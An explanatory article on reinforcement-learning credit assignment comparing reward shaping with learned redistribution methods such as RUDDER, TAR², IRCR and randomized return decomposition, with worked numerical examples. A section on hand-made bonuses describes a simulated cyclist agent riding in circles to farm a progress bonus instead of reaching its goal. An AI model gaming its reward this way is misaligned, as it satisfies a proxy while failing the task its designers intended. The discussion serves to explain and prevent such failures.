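# Reward redistribution and learned credit assignment as substitutes for reward shaping

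## What is credit assignment, and what do these methods replace?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward often comes late. A chess program is rewarded for winning only after the last move, and a language model training on math problems is rewarded only when a checker accepts its final answer. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused the result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to spread the credit for a success over the many decisions behind it.

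A designer can add hand-made bonuses along the way, which is called reward shaping, or a learned model can estimate which steps led to the reward and credit them. Supporters of the learned approach often claim that it speeds up learning and leaves the original objective unchanged, but whether it does depends a good deal on what the model alters.

The word "credit" is used loosely. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question and find that they agree in ordinary language, but that the mathematics remains unsettled. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on language models, Zhang (2026) warns that the word covers two different quantities: how well a step predicts success and how much it caused success. Here, credit means the share of an episode's total reward that a method assigns to one step or action.

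### One small task and its terms

*Blog post to RUDDER*, an online explanation of a 2018 credit-assignment method, describes an agent that must fetch a key, open a door with it and find the treasure behind the door. Some invented numbers make the task small enough to work out by hand. At step 1, the agent either takes the key, which lies beside the starting point, or leaves it for good. It then spends 100 steps in a corridor, where it chooses only whether to look left or right, which affects nothing. At step 102, it either turns the key in the locked door or gives up. If it gets through the door, it finds two chests and opens one at step 103. Opening the left chest, which always holds the treasure, gives a reward of 1. All other steps give 0.

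An episode is one run from start to finish. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next (here, the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open). An action is the agent's choice in a state, and the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward of the episode, which here is 1 or 0. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the result, so it is an outcome reward. The agent aims to learn a policy with the highest expected return.

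An untrained policy might pick up the key half the time, turn it at the door with probability 0.4, and open the left chest half the time. It would then find the treasure in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 of its episodes. The value function V(s) is the average reward the policy collects from state s to the end of the episode. It is 0.1 at the start, 0.2 all the way down the corridor if the policy has the key, and 0.5 once the door is open. If the policy misses the key, it is 0. The value function is therefore flat nearly everywhere and jumps at a few events. A good credit-assignment method should find these jumps.

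The action value Q(s, a) is the same average for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. At step 1, Q is 0.2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. The advantage is the difference between an action's value and the policy's average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Taking the key has an advantage of +0.1, leaving it −0.1. Looking left in the corridor has an advantage of exactly zero.

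Many algorithms also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k. This favours quick rewards and keeps sums finite in tasks that never end. It also shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, the treasure is worth only about 0.36 when the agent decides about the key, 102 steps earlier. At γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

The last term is the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ so that the expected return J rises fastest:

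∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · wₜ ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability of the action that the agent took at step t, and wₜ is a weight. A positive weight makes the action more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. In an undiscounted task, the return, the action value and the advantage can each serve as the weight. All three give the same update on average, but some give much noisier updates than others.

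### Why a late reward is hard to learn from

The simplest way to estimate a value is the Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns from many episodes. The estimate is right on average, but it can take many episodes to become precise if the returns have high variance, meaning they scatter widely around their average. After the agent takes the key, the return is 1 in a fifth of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.4. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.02 takes 400 such episodes. Now suppose the corridor also gives random coins, with a standard deviation of 2, whatever the agent does. The key's effect on the return is the same, but reaching the same precision now takes 10,400 episodes.

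*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with the example of a watch repairer who wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known in advance, but the profit also depends on delivery costs, which vary with snow, traffic jams and flat tyres that are unrelated to the brand. Averaging over completed sales eventually gives the answer.

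In a policy gradient, the same scatter appears as misplaced credit. If each action is weighted by the whole return, a successful episode reinforces all 103 actions equally, the 100 idle glances along with the 3 decisions that mattered. The glances cancel out over enough episodes, but until then they add noise. The problem is much larger in large language models. Zhang points out that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, gives every token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) the same advantage. When a model uses tools over many turns, an episode can run to several hundred thousand tokens, and one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sound steps after it.

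Temporal-difference learning avoids waiting for the end. After each step it moves the value of the previous state towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state:

V(sₜ₋₁) ← V(sₜ₋₁) + α [ rₜ + γ V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) ]

The step size α is a small positive number. The target varies less than a full return would because it uses another estimate instead. But if that estimate is wrong, the target is wrong in the same direction every time, and this systematic error is called bias. Every value in the corridor starts at zero, so picking up the key appears worthless at first.

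The correction reaches earlier states slowly. If all values start at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, and one successful episode updates the states from last to first, the value of the state just before the treasure rises to 0.1, the one before it to 0.01, and the next to 0.001. *Blog post to RUDDER* derives the general rule that over a delay of T − 1 steps, the new information is multiplied by (αγ)^(T−1). If the updates run in the order of play, the first success changes only the last state's value.

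Arjona-Medina and colleagues state, with a proof, that temporal-difference learning needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. In practice, the growth depends on the step size. On a single fixed path with a constant α, the value k steps back reaches half its final level after about k/α passes, so the number of passes grows linearly with the delay. A 100-step delay at α = 0.1 takes roughly 1,000 passes. If α instead shrinks as one over the number of visits, so that V is a plain running average, the number of passes on the same path does grow exponentially. Eligibility traces, one compromise between the two estimators, spread each correction over several recent states at once, though the correction still fades with distance.

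### Bonuses added by hand

In reward shaping, the designer addresses the delay by giving the agent extra rewards for progress, but the agent may learn to collect these rewards and neglect the task. The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider first to balance and then to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. They report, as quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected the bonus on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

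Klassen's lecture slides show how reward shaping can fail, using a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right to encourage progress. One move right and one move left then give a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent without a time limit can collect more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

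The repair is to charge for lost progress as much as the designer pays for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this its general form. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In Klassen's row, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the move right still earns +2, the move left now loses 4, and the round trip loses 2, as it did without a bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form keeps the optimal policies, and that any other added reward may change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

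The formula does not specify how to choose Φ. In one test problem from the 1999 paper, an agent crosses a grid on which each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A second problem adds flags that the agent must collect in order, and its potential counts the flags already collected. Both potentials work because the designer already knew the map and the subgoals. Klassen observes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, since the values left to learn are then zero everywhere, but a designer who could write down that function would not need learning.

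### Reward, gradient or path

Learned credit assignment replaces the designer's knowledge with a model trained on the agent's own episodes. The model can act at three points, and the claim that the objective stays the same means something different at each.

Some methods change the reward itself. Reward redistribution takes the reward of 1 at the treasure and gives parts of it earlier, at the key and at the door, with the aim of keeping the total the same. RUDDER does this by training a network to predict an episode's return and assigning credit where the prediction changes. Related methods learn a reward for each step from episode totals alone. The agent then trains on the new rewards instead of the environment's, so it matters whether the original and new decision problems are return-equivalent, meaning that they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return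 in both. If they are not, the learned reward is a proxy, and a policy can in principle score well on it while finding less treasure.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues stress that reward redistribution differs from shaping, which adds to the late reward but leaves it in place, so learning from the delayed reward that remains can still be very slow. This is a fair criticism of most hand-made potentials, but a weaker one of a potential close to the optimal value function, which, according to Klassen's observation, would leave almost nothing delayed.

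Hindsight and counterfactual methods leave the reward alone and change the weight wₜ in the gradient estimate. Hindsight methods estimate how likely an action was, given the state and what happened later, and compare this hindsight distribution with the policy. The agent took the key in every episode that ended with the treasure, but it takes the key only half the time under the policy, so taking the key gets credit. It looked left at any given corridor step in half of those episodes, the same as under the policy, so looking left gets none. Counterfactual methods compare what followed the action with what would have followed a different one. The stated objective is still the original return, but if the model's probabilities are wrong, the updates may not increase it.

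Memory-based methods mainly change the path value takes back to earlier steps. If the agent's network retrieves its record of picking up the key when the agent is at the door, such a method can pass the value at the door directly to step 1. This skips the 100 corridor steps, where temporal-difference learning would lose most of that value.

These categories overlap. Temporal Value Transport, one of the memory-based methods, carries value back to an earlier step and adds it there as a fictitious reward, so it also changes the reward that the agent trains on. Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who developed a rival method, object that it is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Their own redistributed rewards can also replace the action value in a policy gradient. A practical test is whether a different learning algorithm could use the method's output. Almost any algorithm can train on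 redistributed rewards as if they came from the environment, whereas a hindsight weight is useful only inside the update that it corrects.

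## Why does moving reward within an episode leave the best policy unchanged?

An undiscounted return is the sum of an episode's rewards, regardless of when they arrive. If a method moves reward between steps but keeps every episode's total the same, each policy's expected return is unchanged, and so is the best policy. It is harder to ensure that a learned model and a working training algorithm meet these conditions.

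### Return-equivalence and its proof

Return-equivalent problems differ only in their rewards and give every policy the same expected return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call them strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every trajectory, meaning every full sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. (A single trajectory needs an expected return because the rewards themselves may be random.)

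A coin toss shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails halfway through each episode, whatever the agent does, and the agent receives a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the reward is instead 5 for either outcome, every policy still earns 5 on average from the coin, so the old and new problems are return-equivalent. They are not strictly return-equivalent, because an episode with heads now earns 5 less.

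Theorem 1 in *RUDDER* states that a problem with delayed reward and the same problem with redistributed reward have the same optimal policies. The proof starts from the probability that a policy π produces a given trajectory τ:

P(τ | π) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

This product contains the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's choices, but no rewards, so moving the rewards does not affect it. The policy's expected return is the average of the trajectory returns G(τ), weighted by these probabilities:

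J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

A redistribution, by definition, keeps G(τ) the same for every trajectory. Both factors in the sum are therefore unchanged, so J(π) is the same in both problems for every policy, and a policy with the highest J in one also has the highest J in the other.

The proof shows slightly more than the theorem states, because moving reward within an episode also preserves the whole ranking of policies and the size of the gaps between them. The gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters stays the same too, a property that hindsight methods are designed to achieve directly. However, the proof assumes that the policy does not react to the rewards themselves. An agent that receives its latest reward as an input could behave differently once the rewards move, which would change P(τ | π).

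The proof doesn't require the credit to be accurate. A method could assign the whole return to one irrelevant action in the corridor, and Theorem 1 would still guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also note that two problems can share a best policy without having identical expected returns. It is enough for one problem's expected returns to be a strictly increasing function of the other's, so doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. The function must apply to a policy's expected return, not to the return of each episode. If each episode's return were squared, an even chance of 9 or 0 would average 40.5 and look better than a certain 5, which would become 25, even though the expected return of the gamble is only 4.5.

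### The key and the door in numbers

A shorter version of the key task shows how predictions become credit. The agent waits at step 1, takes the key with probability 1/2 at step 2, and tries the door at step 3. The door opens only with the key, and opening it gives a reward of 10, so the expected return is 5.

A prefix prediction, written gₜ, is a model's estimate of the final return from the part of the episode up to step t. RUDDER's credit for a step is the change in this prediction:

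credit at step t = gₜ − gₜ₋₁, with g₀ = 0

An exact model predicts 5 after step 1. After step 2 it predicts 10 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not, and the prediction stays the same at the door. The credits are therefore 5 for waiting, then +5 with the key or −5 without it, then 0 at the door. They add up to 10 or 0, as the original rewards did. The first 5 arrives in every episode, so it does not affect which action is best.

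The model learned its predictions from a policy that takes the key half the time, but the new rewards preserve the average return of other policies too. A policy that takes the key with probability p earns 10p on average under the original rewards. Under the new rewards, it earns an average of 5 + 5p − 5(1 − p), which is also 10p.

Now suppose the model underestimates the key's value and predicts 8 after the agent takes it. The credits in a successful episode are then 5 and 3, which add up to 8 instead of the true return of 10. RUDDER adds a correction in an extra step after the episode ends, equal to the true return minus the credits already given, which is 10 − 8 = 2.

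| Model and episode | Waiting | Key step | Door | Leftover correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, key taken | 5 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Exact model, key left | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that predicts 8, key taken | 5 | +3 | 0 | +2 | 10 |
| Model that predicts 8, key left | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction uses the actual return, so the new rewards add up to it however poor the model is. If the agent could instead choose a chest at step 2 that always contains 9, and the model valued the chest correctly, the key would still be the best choice. Without the correction, though, the new rewards would total 8 for an episode with the key and 9 for one with the chest, so an agent that maximises them would choose the chest. With the correction, the totals are 10 and 9.

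The correction can also bring back noise. If the door gives 6 or 14 with equal probability, an exact model still predicts the average, 10, after the key. The correction at the end of the episode is then −4 or +4, which restores the randomness that the prediction had removed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of strict return-equivalence. A designer could drop the correction here and keep ordinary return-equivalence, but only if the model's averages are right.

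With the exact model, the agent can expect no further reward after taking or leaving the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal when this holds after every step, and they prove that it holds exactly when the average credit equals the difference between consecutive action values. The average immediate credit then suffices to rank the actions in a state. In the example, the credit of +5 for taking the key equals its advantage, 10 − 5. But a redistribution is optimal only for a particular policy. Once the agent takes the key every time, the correct prediction at step 1 is 10, and the key step should receive no credit.

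### The link to potential-based shaping

The same credits follow from potential-based shaping. Take the prefix prediction as the potential, and set it to zero before the episode starts and after it ends. Without discounting, shaping then adds gₜ − gₜ₋₁ at each step and 0 − g_T at the end, where g_T is the last prediction. The original return G also arrives at the end, so the final payment is

G + (0 − g_T) = G − g_T

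In the example with the mistaken model, the potential goes from 0 to 5 to 8, stays at 8 and then returns to 0, so the shaping rewards are +5, +3, 0 and −8. Adding the original reward of 10 to the final −8 leaves 2, which is the leftover correction.

Unlike the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem, this one depends on the episode's history as well as the current state. The proof above still applies because the shaping rewards in each episode sum to zero, leaving its total reward unchanged.

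*Blog post to RUDDER* claims that RUDDER is not potential-based shaping because it replaces the reward, whereas shaping adds to it. This distinction makes no difference for credits made from prefix predictions, since replacing a final reward of 10 with 2 is the same as adding −8 to it.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues class reward shaping as a special case of redistribution if the potential is zero at both ends of the episode. They propose meeting this condition by either subtracting a constant from the potential or adding an extra state at each end. The formula for the constant divides by 1 − γ^T, which is zero without discounting, so only the extra states work in the undiscounted setting that RUDDER assumes.

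RUDDER still differs from Ng and colleagues' examples because it revises its predictions during training, while their potentials stayed fixed. The definition of redistribution also allows methods other than taking differences between predictions. Two such methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, trace a network's output back to its inputs and can use later events to set the credit for an earlier step. No potential computed from the history so far could reproduce such credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider both methods but prefer differences between predictions, partly because credit that depends on later events tends to vary more.

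A 2018 experiment called Trace-Back compared RUDDER with reward shaping. An agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid. If it opens with a move up and a move right, it loses 50 at the second move and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening gives it 50 at the second move and nothing later. The experiment tested three forms of shaping, each with three potentials based on the redistributed reward, and RUDDER reportedly learned exponentially faster than all of them. This is evidence against those potentials, which left the delayed reward in place, but not against shaping in general. A potential equal to RUDDER's prediction of the return from the episode so far, set to zero at the start and end of the episode, would have produced exactly the same rewards as RUDDER.

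### TAR² and the accuracy of the model

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, accept the link to shaping and base their guarantee on it. Their method, Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution (TAR²), is for teams of agents that share one reward at the end of an episode, so it must divide that reward among agents as well as steps. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had trained a neural network to output a reward for each step. Kapoor and colleagues object that such outputs add up to the team's reward only as closely as the network has learned to fit it, so a guarantee of return-equivalence depends on the model's accuracy.

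In TAR², the network supplies only relative weights. A fixed calculation scales them so that the weights w(t) over the steps add up to 1, and so do the weights w(i, t) over the agents at each step. Agent i then receives at step t

r(i, t) = w(t) · w(i, t) · G

If the team's return is 10, TAR²'s credits sum to 10, whatever the network has learned. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is a form of shaping and keeps the optimal policy regardless of the model's accuracy. RUDDER's leftover correction also makes the totals exact for any model, so their objection does not apply to RUDDER when it includes the correction. TAR² avoids a late reward, but each of its credits is a positive fraction of the return, so every step gets zero in an episode with a return of zero. In the key example, TAR² could not give the −5 for leaving the key.

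The scaling makes the team's total exact, but the proof in the February 2025 version of TAR² does not establish the claim about each agent's optimal policies. The proof defines an agent's potential at a given step as the total credit the agent has received so far in the episode. Any bonus can be written as the difference between successive running totals of itself, even the one that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist in circles, so this property alone cannot make a bonus safe. Shaping is safe because the potential ends at a value the policy cannot influence. In TAR², the running total ends at the agent's share of the return, which the policy can influence.

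With a single agent this does no harm, because the agent's share is the whole return. The formal definition adds the credit to the original reward, so every total doubles. With several agents, the shares can differ between episodes, and the scaling does not prevent an agent from learning to prefer a plan that is worse for the team. Suppose one plan earns the team 10 and gives an agent half of the credit, while another earns 9 and gives it 80 percent. The agent's totals are 10 + 5 = 15 and 9 + 7.2 = 16.2, so it would learn to prefer the second plan. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar danger in one of the schemes they tested for comparison, which they say can induce greediness because it rewards each agent for its individual contribution.

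The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three scenarios from SMACLite, a simplified StarCraft combat benchmark, and three from Google Research Football. They report that it reached higher returns than the other redistribution methods in all six. When they removed the scaling, learning became unstable and the policies got worse. This suggests that exact totals help in practice, but the experiments did not test whether the optimal policy stayed the same.

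### Conditions for the guarantee

The redistributed rewards must add up to exactly the original return on every trajectory the agent can produce, including those missing from the model's training data. A correction for any leftover difference ensures this only if the training system adds it however the episode ends, including at a time limit. If the totals do not match, the agent may learn to exploit the difference.

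Processing rewards after redistribution can also change an episode's total reward. The usual Atari set-up for PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, replaces each reward with its sign. Credits of 5, 3 and 2 would become 1, 1 and 1, so a return of 10 would become 3. In their 2018 Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead divided rewards by the largest reward so far, which keeps the proportions between them.

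The learner must also not discount future reward, unless the redistribution accounts for the discount. RUDDER assumes γ = 1 and episodes that end. Suppose one plan earns 12 and another earns 10, both at step 10. With γ = 0.9, their values at step 1 are 4.65 and 3.87, so the better plan still has the higher value. Now suppose the model can identify the second plan at step 1 and moves its reward of 10 there, while the 12 stays at step 10. The learner compares 10 with 4.65 and chooses the worse plan. At γ = 0.99, the same reversal requires a delay of 19 steps. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its formula includes γ. A redistribution can avoid it by placing 3.87 at step 1 instead of the full 10.

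Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that after an optimal redistribution, the reward generally has to depend on the history, not just the current state and action. Temporal-difference learning usually relies on rewards that depend only on those two.

Suppose two corridors lead to the same room, and the episode's return is always 5. The model predicts a return of 8 after the left corridor and 2 after the right one. Later rewards correct these predictions by −3 and +3, so both routes are worth 5 over the whole episode. If the agent uses both corridors equally often, a learner that stores one value for the room will average the corrections to zero, and so value the left corridor at 8 and the right one at 2. A learner whose value function also receives the history, for example through a recurrent network, can tell the two cases apart.

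Finally, each update must count the redistributed reward that arrives later, unless its expected value is zero. In the chest example, the mistaken model gives an immediate credit of +3 for the key and +4 for the chest. The key brings another +2 at the end, so the totals are exact, but a learner that uses only the immediate credit will choose the chest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a correction that estimates the later reward separately and moves that amount forward. This would raise the key's credit to +5 and reduce the expected later reward to zero.

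### The same optimum but different learning

Theorem 1 implies that an agent that finds the best policy for the new rewards has also found the best policy for the old ones. It does not show that the agent will find that policy, so it does not support the stronger conclusion Arjona-Medina and colleagues draw from it, that even a poor redistribution ensures correct learning. They themselves note that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove, since training can settle on a stable solution that is not optimal.

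There is also a tension between the guarantee and the gain in speed. If an update counts all the redistributed reward from step t onwards, including the leftover correction, the predictions in between cancel and the sum is

G − gₜ₋₁

This is the original return minus a prediction made before the action. The action cannot change that prediction, so subtracting it does not affect which action looks better. Policy-gradient algorithms have long subtracted such a quantity, called a baseline, to reduce noise. Redistribution used this way leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the model predicts, but it does no more than a learned baseline would, and all the noise between the action and the end of the episode remains.

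The larger gain comes from ignoring the later rewards. If the credit for the key is already right, the learner does not need to wait through the corridor or average over what happens there. But this shortcut requires accurate predictions, and Theorem 1 does not. The predictions can be somewhat wrong, as long as the errors do not change the order of the actions. For example, if the chest held 7 instead of 9, the mistaken model would give the chest +2 and the key +3, and the learner would still choose correctly.

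Prediction errors in the corridor can also slow learning. Suppose the prediction rises by 3 at one idle glance and falls by 3 at the next. The total is unchanged, but a learner that uses immediate credit will reinforce the first glance and discourage the second. Random errors cancel over many episodes, though this takes extra training, but an error that the model repeats each time the agent looks left does not cancel. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list such spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations.

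In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing by delaying each reward by a fixed number of steps. They gave any remaining rewards at the end of the episode, which kept the totals and the optimal policy the same. In one task, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each of 256 steps and earns a point for choosing which of eight intervals contains it. The best policy needs no memory, but after a million training steps, with ten random seeds per setting, PPO scored lower as the delay grew. In a version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, scores did not fall steadily as the delay grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that continuous control tasks of this kind may be naturally robust to delayed reward.

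## Can per-step rewards be learned from episode totals?

RUDDER predicts the return from the part of the episode seen so far and credits each step with the resulting change in the prediction. A more direct method fits a fixed reward for each action in each state so that the rewards in each recorded episode add up to its return. Someone could estimate the price of each dish at a restaurant in the same way, from the dishes ordered at past meals and the total of each bill.

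### Fitting rewards to a total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied agents that see only the sum of an episode's rewards, and used least squares to estimate the individual rewards. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = E[ ( R(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ; θ) )² ]

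Here R(τ) is the return of a recorded episode τ, and r̂ is the proxy reward, usually the output of a neural network with parameters θ. The agent plays some episodes, and the training system adjusts θ to fit the recorded returns. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy using r̂ instead of the environment's reward, and the agent plays more episodes with the new policy.

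This method has no leftover correction, so return-equivalence depends on how well the model fits the totals.

### Returns that do not add up

The regression assumes that the return is additive, a sum of terms that each depend on one state and one action. Ren and colleagues consider this reasonable for returns such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes, or the number of products a factory makes. The assumption fails when one step's contribution to the return depends on another step that the state does not record.

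Suppose a vault has two locks. The agent decides whether to open lock A at step 1 and lock B at step 2, and the state at step 2 does not show what happened at step 1. The vault pays 10 if both locks are open and nothing otherwise. This return is not additive. The returns for opening both locks and opening neither add up to 10, while the returns for opening only A and opening only B add up to 0. If the return were additive, the two totals would be equal, because each pair of episodes contains the same four proxy rewards.

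If the data contain all four combinations equally often, the best additive fit predicts 7.5 for opening both locks, 2.5 for opening one and −2.5 for opening neither. Opening either lock therefore appears to be worth 5, whether or not the other is open.

That value of 5 also depends on the policy that collected the data. If the policy opens the locks independently, the estimated value of opening A is 10 times the probability that the policy opens B. For a policy that opens each lock a tenth of the time, the value falls to 1. If each lock also costs 2 to open, the proxy reward for opening one becomes −1, so an agent that maximises it opens neither and earns 0, although opening both would earn 6. As the agent opens the locks less often, new data lower the estimates further. An ordinary policy gradient starting from the same policy would also learn to open them less often, so the regression leaves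 an existing problem unsolved.

Recording whether lock A is open in the state fixes this, because the model can then give a reward of 10 for opening B when A is already open. Any return becomes additive if the state contains the whole history, since the model can put the entire return on the last step, but the agent then again gets only a single delayed reward. RUDDER does not need additivity because its predictions use the history.

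### Many rewards fit the same totals

Even when the return is additive, the regression has more than one answer. Let d(s, a) be an extra term for each step whose sum is the same constant c on every trajectory. Adding it to the proxy reward gives

Σₜ [ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) + d(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) + c

If c is zero, every predicted total stays the same, so r̂ and r̂ + d have the same loss. If c is not zero but all episodes have T steps, subtracting c/T from d at every step makes the extra terms sum to zero. Either way, the ranking of policies by expected total does not change.

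In the three-step version of the key task, opening the door earns a reward of 10. Adding 10 to the reward for taking the key and subtracting 10 from the reward for opening the door doesn't change the total of any episode. The regression therefore fits equally well whether it assigns all the credit to opening the door, which keeps the delay, or to taking the key, which removes it.

These cancelling terms turn out to be potential-based shaping. Consider two routes into the same state. If the future depends only on the current state and action, any continuation that can follow one route can also follow the other. For the total to be constant, the sum of d up to that state must then be the same on both routes. Call this sum Φ(s). The term for one step is the difference between two such sums:

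d(s, a) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the undiscounted form of Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping reward, so if the learner does not discount, the choice between exact fits does not affect the best policy, though it can greatly affect how fast the agent learns. The argument also requires the terms to cancel on every trajectory the agent can produce. Terms that cancel only in the recorded episodes, for example because two actions always occurred together, may not cancel once the policy changes.

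Ren and colleagues also note that episode totals provide little data relative to the number of steps. For example, a thousand episodes of a thousand steps contain a million steps but only a thousand totals. A flexible model can match those totals with many different sets of per-step rewards, some of which give the policy little guidance, so a practical method needs another rule for choosing among them.

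### An equal share for every step

The simplest rule is to treat every step as equally responsible. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, call their version Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). Its proxy reward is the average return of the recorded episodes that contain a given state and action:

r̂(s, a) = E[ R(τ) | (s, a) occurs in τ ]

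IRCR rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and does not train a reward model. In a small task, it keeps a list of returns for each state and action. In a continuous task, where the same state rarely occurs twice, it stores each step with the return of its episode, and the value network averages over similar steps.

If the policy takes the key half the time, IRCR gives (before rescaling) 5 for waiting, 10 for taking the key, 0 for leaving it, and, at the door, 10 with the key or 0 without it. This correctly ranks taking the key above leaving it, and looking left would get the same average as looking right if neither affects the outcome. But the rewards add up to 25 with the key and 5 without it, while the actual episode totals are 10 and 0. Dividing by the number of steps gives 8.33 and 1.67, which still don't match.

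Using IRCR's average as the per-step reward can lead the agent to the wrong policy. In a task with one reward at the end and no repeated states, this average is the action value Q of the policy that collected the data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using action values as per-step rewards can produce a suboptimal policy, while using any policy's advantages preserves the optimal one.

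A small example shows why. At a crossroads, the left road always leads to a prize of 6. The right road leads to two boxes, one containing 10 and one empty, and the policy that collected the data picks the full box only a tenth of the time. Under that policy, the action values on the left are 6 for the turn and 6 for taking the prize, for a total of 12. On the right they are 1 for the turn and 10 for the full box, for a total of 11. An agent that maximises the sum goes left and gets 6 instead of the 10 available on the right.

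If the data policy turns each way half the time, its average return from the crossroads is 3.5. The advantages add up to 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 for going left and −2.5 + 9 = 6.5 for going to the full box. Each sum is the path's true return minus 3.5, so the sums rank the two paths correctly.

Gangwani and colleagues recompute their averages as the policy changes, which can correct such an error if the agent keeps trying the right-hand road. They compare the process to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples a group of policies and builds the next group from the best ones. They leave a proof of convergence to future work.

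### Predicting the return from a few steps

Randomized return decomposition (RRD), the method of Ren and colleagues, combines the regression with a preference for even credit. Its original purpose was to save computation. The ordinary loss needs the model's output at every step of an episode, which is expensive when episodes are long. RRD instead draws K of the T steps at random, adds up their proxy rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total:

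L_RRD(θ) = E[ ( R(τ) − (T/K) Σₜ∈I r̂(sₜ, aₜ; θ) )² ]

I is the random set of K steps. The estimated total is correct on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and squaring the error turns that variation into an extra cost. Ren and colleagues prove that

L_RRD = L + E[ T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ]

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the proxy rewards within one episode. Suppose the model puts all 10 points at the key in a three-step episode. The full sum is right. But if K = 2, the estimate is 15 for two of the three possible pairs of steps and 0 for the other, so the squared error averages 50. An even split of 3.33 per step would have no error at all.

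The subset size K sets the strength of this penalty. At K = T, the penalty is zero and RRD is the plain regression. At K = 1, if all episodes have the same length and the model can represent any function, the solution is IRCR's average divided by T. In an episode of 1,000 steps, raising K from 1 to 64 cuts the weight on the variance by about 98.5 percent.

The key task, again with the key taken in half of the episodes, shows what the penalty changes:

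| Proxy reward | Waiting | Taking key | Opening door | Leaving key | Failing at door | Total with key | Total without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit at the door | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All credit at the key | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Exact fit with the smallest penalty | 1.67 | 4.17 | 4.17 | −0.83 | −0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| RRD with K = 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 8.33 | 1.67 |

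The plain regression loss is zero for each of the first three rows, so the data don't favor any of them over the others. The variance penalty selects the third because it is the smoothest fit. That row moves half of the difference between success and failure forward to the key and leaves the other half at the door.

### Robots paid at the end of the run

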